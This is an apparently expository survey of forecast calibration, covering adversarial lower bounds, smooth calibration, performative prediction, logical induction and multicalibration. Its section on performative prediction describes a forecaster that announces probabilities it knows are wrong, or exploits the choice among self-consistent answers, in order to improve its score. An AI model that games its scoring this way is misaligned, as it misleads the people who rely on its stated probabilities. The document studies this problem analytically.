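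### Covering up old errors

Proving that T^(2/3) is the best possible rate is harder than it might seem. The simple argument divides a million days into 100 epochs of 10,000 days, with a 1% chance of rain in the first epoch, 2% in the next, and so on up to 100%. A forecaster who announces these true chances has an error of about 31 at each value on average, for a total of about 3,100.

A dishonest forecaster does much better by saying 50.5% every day. This merges all the epochs into one group, and the final error is only about 330. Qiao and Valiant prevent this with what they call early stopping. After 250,000 days, this forecaster has predicted about 126,000 rainy days and seen about 32,500. If the adversary keeps every remaining day dry, the gap can only grow. In general, the adversary adds up the excess rain at forecast values where it has rained too often, and separately the missing rain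 at values where it has rained too rarely. At least one of these sums is half the current error or more. Rain on every remaining day preserves the first sum, and dry weather preserves the second.

The forecaster can also offset earlier errors. Suppose that, among days with a forecast of 50%, it has rained on 40 more than expected. If the true chance later drops to 25%, the forecaster can keep saying 50%, which reduces the excess by 0.25 a day on average and removes it in about 160 days. To prevent this, the adversary should move the true chance above 50%, where saying 50% would increase the excess. Qiao and Valiant call this strategy sidestepping.

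### The sign-preservation game

Qiao and Valiant turned the contest into a game played on a row of empty cells, each standing for a possible chance of rain. In each round, the pointer chooses an empty cell and the labeler puts a plus or a minus in it. A plus means that it rained too often in that epoch, and a minus that it rained too rarely. A later move to the left of a plus removes it, because a lower chance of rain lets the forecaster repair the error. Likewise, a later move to the right of a minus removes it, because a higher chance of rain lets the forecaster repair that error. The pointer wants as many signs as possible to survive, and the labeler wants as few as possible.

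On a board of three cells, the pointer should start in the middle. It then moves to the right-hand cell if the labeler writes a plus and to the left-hand cell if the labeler writes a minus. Either way, the first sign and the one written next both survive. Starting at the left end would be a mistake because the labeler would write a minus there, which any later move would remove.

With seven cells, standing for chances of 12.5%, 25% and so on up to 87.5%, the pointer can save three signs. One possible game goes like this:

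| Round | Cell | Sign | Where the next move must go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | plus | above 50% |
| 2 | 75% | minus | between 50% and 75% |
| 3 | 62.5% | either | the game ends |

Now suppose each round is an epoch of 10,000 days and the forecaster always announces the true chance. Random variation leaves errors of about 40, 35 and 39 at the three values, and the forecaster cannot correct them, so the total is about 113. Tossing a fair coin for all 30,000 days would leave an error of only about 69. If each epoch lasts L days, every surviving sign contributes an error of order √L. A forecaster who avoids this by announcing something other than the true chance builds up a different error, which the adversary can preserve by stopping early.

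Halving the board this way quickly uses up its cells, because saving t signs takes 2^t − 1 cells. Qiao and Valiant therefore nest boards inside one another and accept losing some signs. A board of 255 cells lasts for 8 rounds with no signs lost. Replacing each cell with another such board gives 65,025 cells and 64 rounds, and at least 21 signs survive. Halving alone would save only 15 on a board of that size. Repeating the nesting gives the exponent 0.528.

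Dagan and colleagues improve the exponent with an adversary that doesn't look at the forecasts. On the three-cell board, for example, a pointer could start in the middle and then go left or right by coin toss. The first sign survives half the time, whatever the labeler wrote. Dagan and colleagues build a larger version of this idea into a random weather sequence that doesn't depend on the forecaster's record. Their lower bound therefore applies to questions whose answers are already settled, and to a forecaster that knows exactly how the sequence was generated.

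### From the game to better forecasters

Dagan and colleagues changed the rules to let the pointer reuse cells whose signs have been removed, and showed that in this version a good strategy for the labeler also yields a good forecaster. If the pointer could always preserve a fixed fraction of the signs on a board of n cells after n rounds, T^(2/3) would be the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors. But they proved that the labeler can limit the number of surviving signs to about n^(1−ε) for some positive ε.

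The labeler splits the board into two halves. Any move in the right half removes every minus from the left half, and any move in the left half removes every plus from the right half, so a pointer who keeps switching loses many signs. A pointer who spends a long time on the left and then moves permanently to the right loses only the minuses. From then on, the labeler favours minuses, which the earlier removals have left room for, and so adds fewer pluses to the ones that survived. The labeler applies the same strategy within each half, each quarter, and so on down to single cells.

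To use such a strategy, a forecaster who knows the true chance of rain rounds it down when the labeler writes a plus and up when the labeler writes a minus. If the forecaster rounds down, it will probably rain more often than the forecast value on days with that forecast. The forecaster can repair this error whenever the true chance later falls below that value, so choosing the rounding direction well creates more opportunities for repair. As in Hart's proof, the minimax theorem removes the need to know the true chance.

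Dai and Fishelson simplified the labeler's strategy and used a computer search to choose its settings, which gave ε ≈ 0.034. The improvement is only asymptotic. Their bound on the number of surviving signs includes a constant above 10^20, so for a game with as many rounds as cells, it is useful only when the board has more than about 10^593 cells. The true number may be far smaller than the bound. Their search found settings that would lower the final exponent by only another 0.000000006, so further progress probably needs a new strategy or a sharper analysis.

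### Treating nearly equal forecasts alike

Much of this difficulty arises because calibration error groups forecasts by their exact value. Forecasts of 60.01% and 60.02% fall into separate groups, so a tiny change to the forecasts can make the error jump. Qiao and Zheng (2024) point out in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* that sorting forecasts into bins doesn't solve this, because a tiny change can still push a forecast across the boundary between two bins.

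Smooth calibration error avoids the jump. Write pₜ for the forecast on day t and xₜ for the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Then

$$\text{smooth calibration error}=\max_f \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)\,(x_t-p_t)$$

where f assigns each forecast value a weight between −1 and 1, and the weights of two values may differ by no more than the values themselves do. Without that last condition, the formula would give ordinary calibration error, because f could be 1 wherever it rained too often and −1 wherever it rained too rarely. The condition forces nearly equal forecasts to have nearly equal weights, so their errors can cancel. Suppose 500 of 1,000 coin tosses land heads, and the forecasts are all different but within 0.001 of 50%. The ordinary calibration error is about 500, while the smooth calibration error is at most about 1.5.

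Calibration distance, a related measure that is easier to picture, is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would have made them perfectly calibrated. In the coin example, moving every forecast to 50% requires a total change of at most 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. Calibration distance never exceeds ordinary calibration error, because one way to make the forecasts calibrated is to replace each forecast value with the frequency of rain on the days when the forecaster used it. For instance, if 40 of 50 answers with a confidence of 90% are correct, this method moves 50 forecasts by 0.1 each, for a total change of 5, which equals their contribution to ordinary calibration error.

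### A deterministic forecaster that succeeds

Qiao and Zheng proved that some forecaster keeps both measures to order √T against any adversary. Their proof used the minimax theorem, and computing the strategy directly would require solving an extremely large game. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) later presented a simple, fast and deterministic forecaster.

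The argument starts with an imaginary forecaster that can look ahead. Its possible forecasts are 0, 1/m, 2/m, ..., 1, and for each value it tallies the number of rainy days minus the number forecast. Each day it finds two neighbouring values where it hasn't rained too rarely at the lower one or too often at the upper one. Foster and Hart's hedging procedure chooses between two such values at random, but the look-ahead forecaster chooses after seeing whether it rains. If it rains, it picks the upper value, where the extra rain reduces any shortfall. If it stays dry, it picks the lower value, where the dry day reduces any excess. Each tally therefore stays between -1 and 1, and the total calibration error is at most m + 1.

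A real forecaster can't look ahead, but after each day it can work out what the look-ahead forecaster would have chosen. It keeps that forecaster's tallies, finds the same two neighbouring values, and announces either of them, for example always the lower. Its forecast is never more than 1/m away from the look-ahead choice. Adding up these differences and the look-ahead forecaster's own error gives

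$$\text{calibration distance}\;\le\;\frac{T}{m}+m+1$$

Setting m = √T, where T is the number of forecasts, makes the bound 2√T + 1. For a million forecasts, that is 2,001, or about 0.002 per forecast. Choosing m this way requires knowing T in advance, but *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) gives a version that starts with a small guess for T and restarts with double that guess each time the number of forecasts reaches it.

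The earlier adversary, which makes rain fall only when the forecast is below 50%, shows what has changed. With steps of 10%, the first two days might look like this:

| Day | Neighbouring values | Forecast | Weather | Look-ahead choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% and 50% | 40% | rain | 50% |
| 2 | 50% and 60% | 50% | dry | 50% |

All the tallies are then back at zero, and the pattern can repeat. After 100 days, it has rained on all 50 days with a forecast of 40% and on none of the 50 days with a forecast of 50%. The ordinary calibration error is 50 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.5 = 55. Yet changing every 40% to 50% would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated, and the changes would total only 50 × 0.1 = 5. The adversary still wins by the ordinary measure, but only because that measure requires each exact forecast value to match the frequency of rain on the days it was used, and this requirement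 makes randomness necessary.

Relaxing the calibration requirement leaves some users worse off. Suppose forecasts come in steps of 1% and alternate between 49% and 50%, and it rains only on the 49% days. Somebody who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is at least 50% would be wrong every day. A user who picked a new threshold at random between 25% and 75% each day would be wrong on about 51% of days, which is no worse than one should expect when it rains half the time and the forecasts barely vary. In this case the user supplies the randomness instead of the forecaster. Smooth calibration is enough for users who respond gradually to small changes in a forecast. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) proves strong guarantees for omniprediction, in which one set of forecasts serves many users with different losses.

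### Why the square root is the limit

Qiao and Zheng found that a forecaster who knows that a coin is fair can keep its expected calibration distance to order (log T)^(3/2) by being slightly dishonest. This beats √T, which at first seems to be the best any forecaster can do on fair coin tosses, even by the smooth measure.

In a million tosses, the forecaster says 50% for the first half, after which the number of heads is typically about 350 above or below expectation. If it is above, the forecaster then says slightly more than 50%. A shift of only 0.0007 on each of the remaining 500,000 tosses offsets the 350 on average. The penalty is roughly the sum of the squared shifts, 500,000 × 0.0007², or about 0.25. Because random variation can still leave a gap between the number of heads and the sum of the forecasts, the full strategy uses a somewhat larger shift until the gap crosses zero, then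 repeats the process on the remaining tosses. Qiao and Zheng concede that this is a drawback of calibration distance as a measure, since it gives a forecaster a reason to avoid stating the true chance.

Their own adversary tossed fair coins and then stopped early, forcing an error of only T^(1/3). In November 2026, Ji and Gu closed the gap with an adversary that penalizes the small corrections. They developed the proof's ideas partly with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra.

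The adversary tracks S, the total number of rainy days so far minus the sum of the forecasts. Each day it sets the chance of rain to

$$q=\frac12+\lambda S,\qquad \lambda=\frac{3}{4\sqrt{T}}$$

If S ever reaches √T/3 in size, the adversary stops tossing coins. It makes every later day wet if S is positive and dry if S is negative, so S can't move back towards zero. Weighting every forecast by 1, or every forecast by −1, then shows that the smooth calibration error is at least √T/3. Until S reaches that size, q stays between 25% and 75%.

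To avoid this outcome, the forecaster has to keep reducing S towards zero. For example, in a sequence of a million days, the chance of rain is 65% when S is 200, and reducing S by an average of 0.01 a day requires a forecast of 66%. A forecaster that does this repeatedly is overconfident, because its forecasts are further from 50% than the true chances are. The weights f(p) = 1/2 − p measure this overconfidence, which here averages (0.66 − 0.5) × 0.01 = 0.0016 a day. If the chance of rain were 50%, the same correction would give an average of only 0.01² = 0.0001.

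The proof compares two expected daily changes. The overconfidence score A, which is the running total from the weights 1/2 − p, grows on average by

$$(q-p)^2-\lambda S(q-p)$$

and the square of S grows on average by

$$q(1-q)+(q-p)^2+2S(q-p)$$

Any correction makes S(q − p) negative, which holds down S² but increases A. Multiplying the growth of S² by λ/2 and adding it to the growth of A cancels the terms containing S(q − p), leaving a sum of at least λq(1 − q)/2 a day, whatever the forecaster does. Since q is between 25% and 75%, q(1 − q) is at least 3/16, and the sum is at least 9/(128√T) a day. Over T days of coin tossing, A + λS²/2 reaches at least 9√T/128 on average. Using the weights 1 − p or −p, depending on the sign of S, converts this into a lower bound on smooth calibration error.

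It remains to allow for days lost to an early stop. Let m be the forecaster's expected smooth calibration error. Every early stop means an error of at least √T/3, so the probability of one is at most 3m/√T, and the coin tossing lasts at least T − 3m√T days on average. Hence

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{9}{128\sqrt T}\left(T-3m\sqrt T\right),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad m\;\ge\;\frac{9}{155}\sqrt T$$

The upper and lower bounds now grow at the same rate, but their constant factors are far apart. For calibration distance over a million forecasts, Ji and Gu's argument gives a lower bound of 29, while Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give an upper bound of 2,001.

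Ji and Gu show that the adversary doesn't need to watch the forecasts either. It can simulate the forecaster in advance, using the average of the possible forecasts each day, and fix a sequence of outcomes that forces the same error. Randomizing doesn't help the forecaster here, because replacing random forecasts with their averages never increases the scores the proof uses. For ordinary calibration error, the same replacement would produce a deterministic forecaster, which an adversary can always defeat.

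## Questions whose answers depend on the forecast or on unfinished computation

A forecaster cannot give a correct probability of "yes" for the question "Will you give 'yes' a probability below 50% on this question?" Any forecast below 50% makes the answer yes, so the right probability was 100%, and any other forecast makes the answer no, so the right probability was 0%.

The answer to this question is yes whenever the forecast is below 50%, the same rule the adversary uses to decide when it rains. Randomizing doesn't help here, because the answer depends on the number drawn. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 49% and 51%, the answer is yes after every 49% and no after every 51%. The smooth calibration error would be small, since about half the answers are yes, but anyone who hears the forecast knows the answer for certain. If the forecaster abstains, the answer is no. The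 forecaster can know this but can't express it as a probability, because a forecast below 50% would make the answer yes.

### When a self-consistent forecast exists

Let f(p) be the chance that the event happens once the forecaster has announced p. A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point of f, if f(p) = p. In the question above, f(p) is 1 for every p below one-half and 0 for every other p. Because of this jump, f has no fixed point, so no forecast is self-consistent.

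If f is continuous, there is always a self-consistent forecast, meaning a p where f(p) = p. Because f(p) is a probability, f(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1, so by continuity it must equal zero for some p. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to extend this result to any finite number of outcomes.

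A little blurring removes the jump. Suppose an imprecise instrument reads the forecast, so that the chance of a yes falls linearly from 100% at a forecast of 49% to 0% at 51%. Then 50% is self-consistent, because it produces a yes half the time. The forecaster still has to be very precise, since announcing 50.1% would lower the chance of a yes to 45%.

### Forecasts that change the world

Many forecasts influence the events they predict, though few practical questions mention their own forecast. A bank charges more interest to a borrower it rates as risky, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020) and distinguish two standards for the models that make them. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the outcomes that its own use produces. A performatively optimal model has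 the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the outcomes its own use would produce.

They illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast. In a simplified version, the chance of heads is 64% when the forecast is 50%, and it rises by 3 points for every 10 points added to the forecast.

| Forecast | Resulting chance of heads | Expected squared error |
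| --- | --- | --- |
| 64% | 68.2% | 0.219 |
| 70% (stable) | 70% | 0.210 |
| 85% (optimal) | 74.5% | 0.201 |

The forecaster gets the best score by saying 85%, although it knows that the coin will then land heads only 74.5% of the time. Exaggerating makes the coin more predictable, which improves the score by more than the penalty for misstating the chance.

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining their models. If a model starts with a forecast of 64%, heads comes up 68.2% of the time, so retraining moves the forecast to 68.2%, then to about 69.5%, and so on toward the stable forecast of 70%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges like this if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, curved like a bowl) and the outcomes don't respond too strongly to the model. If any one of these conditions fails, the forecast may never settle. On the opening question,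 a forecast of 0% produces a yes, so retraining moves the forecast to 100%, which produces a no, and the cycle repeats.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) allows the model's influence to be arbitrarily strong, provided that some part of the target, such as an item's intrinsic quality, doesn't depend on the model. Suitably regularized retraining then converges to the direction of that part. This is weaker than calibration, which also requires the probabilities to be the right size.

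### Scores that reward influence

Proper scoring rules, which reward honest forecasts, assume that forecasts do not influence the outcomes they predict. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, while most later work takes it for granted.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the problem in the coin example is general. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast scores better, even when the forecast's influence is dampened. If f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability one no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both self-consistent and best-scoring.

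The reason is easiest to see with the Brier score. If the forecaster moves away from a self-consistent forecast by a small amount h, the penalty for inaccuracy is proportional to h². But the chance of the event shifts in proportion to h, and its unpredictability generally does too. If the move makes the event more predictable and h is small enough, the gain from predictability is larger than the penalty. A self-consistent forecast of exactly 50% is an exception, because unpredictability peaks there and a small move barely changes it.

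The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecaster has. Under the Brier score with two outcomes, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting chance is at most the slope of f times the forecast's distance from 50%. For the coin this is 0.3 × 35 = 10.5 points, which matches the gap in the table. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes, and the straight-line distance between the stated and resulting probabilities averaged 0.10. These were toy worlds, so the figure only roughly indicates the errors to expect elsewhere.

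Their example of a bank run is more worrying. A newspaper publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run becomes

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}\left(p-\tfrac{1}{10}\right)\left(p-\tfrac{3}{5}\right)\left(p-\tfrac{9}{10}\right)$$

This function has three self-consistent forecasts. The table adds the expected Brier score for each of them and for a forecast of 100%.

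| Forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Lower scores are better, so a forecaster whose only goal is a low score should announce that a run is certain. Restricting it to self-consistent forecasts would not solve the problem, because 90% scores as well as 10%. The 60% forecast is perfectly calibrated but has the worst score of the four. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that self-consistent forecasts usually exist but can score arbitrarily badly.

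When there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, some proper scoring rule makes the best-scoring forecast as accurate as one likes. But Oesterheld and colleagues showed that high accuracy requires stakes that vary enormously with the forecast, perhaps millions of dollars near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had earlier constructed rules that prevent manipulation in a particular two-outcome model. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a level that grows with the forecaster's influence.

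A more promising approach is to stop rewarding the forecaster for its influence. Retraining does this by treating the latest outcome probabilities as fixed and fitting the forecast to them. In the bank example, repeated retraining moves any starting forecast below 60% to 10%, and any above 60% to 90%. The forecaster no longer chooses the outcome to improve its score, but the bank's chance of survival now depends on an arbitrary starting forecast.

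*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) argues that having several self-consistent answers is the main danger, because a system could learn to exploit whatever rule selects among them. It proposes reporting a set of probabilities that a rule determines in advance. Under a mild assumption, this set is the interval between the chance without any forecast and the self-consistent forecast that repeated questioning would reach. If the chance of a run were 30% without a forecast and repeated questioning would reach 10%, the report would be "10% to 30%". This is less informative than a single number, but the system cannot choose which answer to report.

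A forecaster could also give conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a run if the central bank steps in and the chance if it doesn't. Publishing these two numbers can't make either of them wrong if the forecast affects the run only through the central bank's decision.

### Ignorance of what already follows from one's knowledge

A forecaster can also be ignorant of something it has all the information to work out. The definition of pi determines whether a very distant digit is a 7, but computing that digit may take more time than the forecaster has. A sensible forecast would be 10%.

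Ordinary probability theory rules out this forecast. If the digit is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a coherent forecaster has to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Dawid required his Bayesian to be coherent, so it must know every mathematical consequence of what it knows.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replaced this requirement with one that a computer can meet. They imagine a market that trades shares in every sentence of a formal language. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. A slow theorem-prover proves more theorems each day, and the prices should predict what it will eventually prove.

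A trader is a program that takes the day number n and outputs buy and sell orders that depend on the prices so far. It is efficient if it computes its orders in time polynomial in n. A trader can profit from mistakes in the prices without understanding the sentences. Suppose the prover has shown that at least one of two sentences is true, and they cost 20 and 30 cents. A trader that buys one share of each pays 50 cents for a package worth at least $1, even if the prover never settles either sentence.

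Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that is logically consistent with the prover's output so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit over time. The *logical induction criterion* requires that no efficient trader exploits the market. A market that meets it is a *logical inductor*.

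### How the algorithm sets prices

A sentence can refer to its own price, such as one that is true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents. A trader that could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell otherwise would profit at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each order to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

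For a single trader, the algorithm can find suitable prices by raising the price of every sentence the trader would buy and lowering the price of every sentence it would sell, always staying between $0 and $1. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm searches for an approximation of these prices good enough to limit the trader's gain on day n to 2^(−n) dollars, which adds up to less than $1 over all time.

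The algorithm handles every efficient trader at once by combining them into a single firm. The kth trader on its list joins on day k. For each whole number b, the algorithm adds a copy of that trader, reduces the copy's orders so that it can't lose more than b dollars, and gives it a weight of 2^(−k−b) within the firm. These weights keep the combined losses to at most $2. If any trader could exploit the market, its gains would eventually outweigh those losses, so the firm would exploit the market too. But the algorithm sets its prices so that the firm gains less than $1 in total, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

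### What the prices get right

The calibration theorem concerns lists of sentences that a program can generate efficiently and that the prover will eventually prove or disprove. Suppose the price of the nth sentence on day n falls between a and b on infinitely many days, with days when the price is near a or b given only partial weight. If the share of true sentences on those days approaches a limit, that limit lies between a and b. If the share has no limit, it still comes arbitrarily close to some value in the range infinitely often.

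In the second case, calibration can look bad for long periods. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, in which every sentence in a block states that the same unpredictable digit of pi is even. A probability of 50% is right for the sentences in each new block. But after the first four blocks, at least 1,000 of the 1,111 sentences have the same truth value, and a later block can reverse the majority.

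The guarantee is stronger with feedback, meaning that an efficient program can work out the earlier answers in time for the next forecast. The average difference between price and truth then shrinks to zero on any infinite selection of forecast days that an efficient trader could choose using the price history, again with gradual cut-offs.

Suppose the nth sentence states that a certain digit of pi is a 7, and the positions of these digits grow so fast that the market can't compute the digits in time. If no efficient selection of the sentences has a long-run share of true ones other than 10%, the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to the sensible answer, 10%. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi are this unpredictable, so this condition is an assumption.

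The introspection theorem covers a logical inductor's knowledge of its own prices. Let the nth question be whether the price of some sentence on day n lies between a and b. The inductor gives "yes" a probability close to 1 if the price is inside that range by at least a small margin, and close to 0 if it is outside by at least that margin. Both the margin and the error shrink to zero as n grows. The theorem guarantees nothing for prices closer than the margin to a or b, which leaves room for self-referential sentences.

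By the theorem on paradoxes, if a sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below p, that price converges to p as n grows. A logical inductor's answer to the question that opened this section therefore approaches 50%. When p is 80%, the prices settle so close to 80% that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side of it they will fall on. The share of these sentences that have been true so far comes arbitrarily close to 80% infinitely often. The algorithm is deterministic, and anyone with enough computing power can work out afterwards whether a given price was just below or just above 80%.

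When p = 50%, the list of sentences is the adversary that beats every deterministic forecaster, so the ordinary calibration error stays large. The calibration theorem still holds because it groups prices into ranges with gradual edges.

Logical inductors also trust their future probabilities, in a qualified sense. Roughly, a logical inductor gives a sentence a probability of at least about 95% now, conditional on its future probability for that sentence being above 95%. The trust is qualified because of paradoxical sentences. If a sentence is true exactly when its future probability is below 50%, then conditional on that probability being exactly 50%, the sentence is false, and a logical inductor gives it a probability near zero.

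### No usable rate

All these guarantees concern the long run. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a market is a logical inductor, so the criterion permits absurd prices for the first billion days.

There is also no general way to compute a deadline for learning theorems. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence and any threshold below 100%, a day after which the sentence's probability must stay above the threshold if the sentence is provable. The probability of an unprovable sentence approaches a limit below 100%, so for some threshold it would be too low after the named day. We could then find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether its probability is ever too low after a named day. No program can do this for a theory strong enough to describe computations.

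The algorithm is also far too slow to use, because it searches for prices by brute force and tries every efficient trader. Users cannot direct it towards a question that matters. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a theoretical ideal.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) considers whether markets like those in logical induction could handle claims that neither proof nor observation can settle, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one way to address uncertainty about mathematics. The argument about deadlines applies to every logical inductor, so a method with a usable deadline would have to meet a weaker criterion or cover a narrower class of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested trying very simple traders and approximate prices in a limited subject area, but left open whether this would work in practice.

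## Calibration within groups of questions

Suppose a system answers equal numbers of questions about history and law, and gives every answer 80% confidence. It is right 95% of the time on history and 65% of the time on law. Since 80% of its answers are correct overall, it is perfectly calibrated across all the questions, but its confidence is 15 percentage points too high on law. Now suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%. The system answers every question because its confidence is 80%, and on average it gains 0.8 points per history question and loses 0.4 per law question.

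Ordinary calibration permits this because it averages over all answers with the same forecast. The strictest remedy would be calibration for each question, so that the forecast equals the chance of answering that question correctly. No method can guarantee this from a finite sample without further assumptions, even when past and future questions come from the same fixed distribution.

### Why the guarantee can't reach single questions

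Suppose one system has an 80% chance of answering any given question correctly, while another always answers the same 80% of questions correctly and always gets the other 20% wrong. No visible feature separates the questions the second system gets right from those it gets wrong. If no question appears twice, the two systems' records look alike. But the right forecast for a new question is 80% for the first system, and either 100% or 0% for the second, depending on the question. A longer record doesn't help, because it still contains only one answer to each question.

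Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, turn this into a bound. Suppose a method reports an interval for each question, and 95% of the intervals are guaranteed to contain the true chance of a correct answer, whatever the distribution. The method can't rule out the second system, for which every chance is 0 or 1, so 95% of its intervals must also contain the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If the system's chance is actually 50% on every question, at least 90% of the intervals contain both 0.5 and either 0 or 1. Those intervals are at least 0.5 wide, so the average width is at least 0.45, however many past answers the method uses. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves a lower bound that holds for every distribution in which questions never repeat, so a method with this guarantee can't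 report narrow intervals even when the true chances follow a simple pattern.

The problem also affects Platt scaling and temperature scaling, two popular ways of correcting a model's confidence. Both pass the model's scores through a smooth increasing curve, which leaves as many distinct forecasts as there were scores. If nearly every question has its own score, there are still too few answers at each forecast to average. Gupta and colleagues proved that no method of this type can guarantee calibration for all distributions and all models, even with unlimited data, although it may work well in a particular case. Sorting the scores into a fixed number of bins makes a guarantee possible. With ten bins and 10,000 past answers in each, their bound puts every bin's forecast within about two percentage points of the true frequency, with 95% confidence.

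A possible compromise is a guarantee for every sizeable group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) considers a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, for example by 10 to 15 mmHg. Standard methods can ensure that 95% of such statements hold across all patients, but the statements might all be false for patients under 25. Suppose the doctor wants 95% to hold within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. A crude solution is to widen the ranges until 99.5% of the statements hold overall. Then 0.5% of patients get a false statement, and even if they all belong to the same group, they make up at most 5% of it.

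Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this. "Every group" includes any group in which the failures happen to be concentrated, and a finite sample can't rule out such a group. Better results are possible if the guarantee only has to cover a limited list of groups, such as groups of patients who are similar by some fixed measure. Barber and colleagues give a method for this, and how well it works depends on how complex the list is.

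### Calibration on a list of groups

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to probabilities and called it multicalibration. Its motivation was fairness in decisions such as lending. If few members of a community repay their loans, a bank could assign every member the community's average chance of repayment. This is calibrated, but it shuts out the members who would have repaid.

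To define multicalibration, take a list of groups and a tolerance α. For each group S and forecast value v, let S_v be the members of S that get the forecast v. The forecaster is multicalibrated if

$$\left|\,(\text{average true chance in } S_v) - v\,\right| \le \alpha$$

for every group on the list and every value, with exceptions for at most a fraction α of each group. If the only group is the set of all questions, this is ordinary calibration. If every single question is a group, it requires knowing every chance. Lists between these extremes give guarantees of intermediate strength.

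The groups may overlap, which rules out calibrating on each group separately. A long question about law belongs to both "law" and "long questions", but can have only one forecast. The groups must also be recognizable before the outcome is known. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than the second city's, but they can't be a group because nobody could have identified them in advance. For the same reason, "questions the system will get wrong" can't be a group.

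The algorithm starts with any forecasts, such as 50% for everything or the output of an existing model. It looks for a set of questions, defined by a group and a forecast value, where the average forecast is too far from the observed frequency. It skips sets too small to measure. When it finds such a gap, it shifts all the forecasts in that set by the gap and searches again. It stops when no large gap remains.

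In an example using the system above, the tolerance is 5 points and the list has three groups: history, law, and long questions. Half of the questions in each subject are long.

| Correction | History, short | History, long | Law, short | Law, long | Drop in squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting forecasts | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | |
| History at 80%: raise by 15 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% | 0.0113 |
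| Law at 80%: lower by 15 | 95% | 95% | 65% | 65% | 0.0113 |
| Long at 65%: lower by 15 | 95% | 95% | 65% | 50% | 0.0056 |
| Law at 65%: raise by 15 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 50% | 0.0056 |
| True accuracy | 98% | 92% | 80% | 50% | |

The third correction created the problem that the fourth fixed. Once the long law questions had moved to 50%, the only law questions left at 65% were the short ones, and the system gets 80% of those right. The long history questions are still 3 points off, which is within the tolerance.

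### Why the corrections come to an end

Since one correction can spoil another group, the process might seem able to go on forever. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that it stops by tracking the squared error of the forecasts. Suppose a set contains a share s of all questions, its forecast is v, and a fraction q of its answers are correct. Its mean squared error is q(1 − q) + (q − v)², by the same formula that splits the Brier score. Moving the forecast from v to q removes the second term and leaves the first alone. Over all questions, the squared error therefore falls by

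$$s\,(q-v)^2$$

Correcting a gap of 15 points on a set with 10% of the questions lowers the squared error by 0.1 × 0.15² = 0.00225. If all forecasts start at 50%, the squared error starts at 0.25 and can't fall below zero, so at most 111 corrections of this size are possible. The same argument limits the number of corrections for any tolerance and any minimum set size.

The algorithm has only a measured frequency r, which differs a little from q. The drop is then s[(q − v)² − (q − r)²], which is positive as long as the measurement error is smaller than the gap between q and v. If the error is at most half the gap, the drop is at least three quarters of what it would be if r equaled q.

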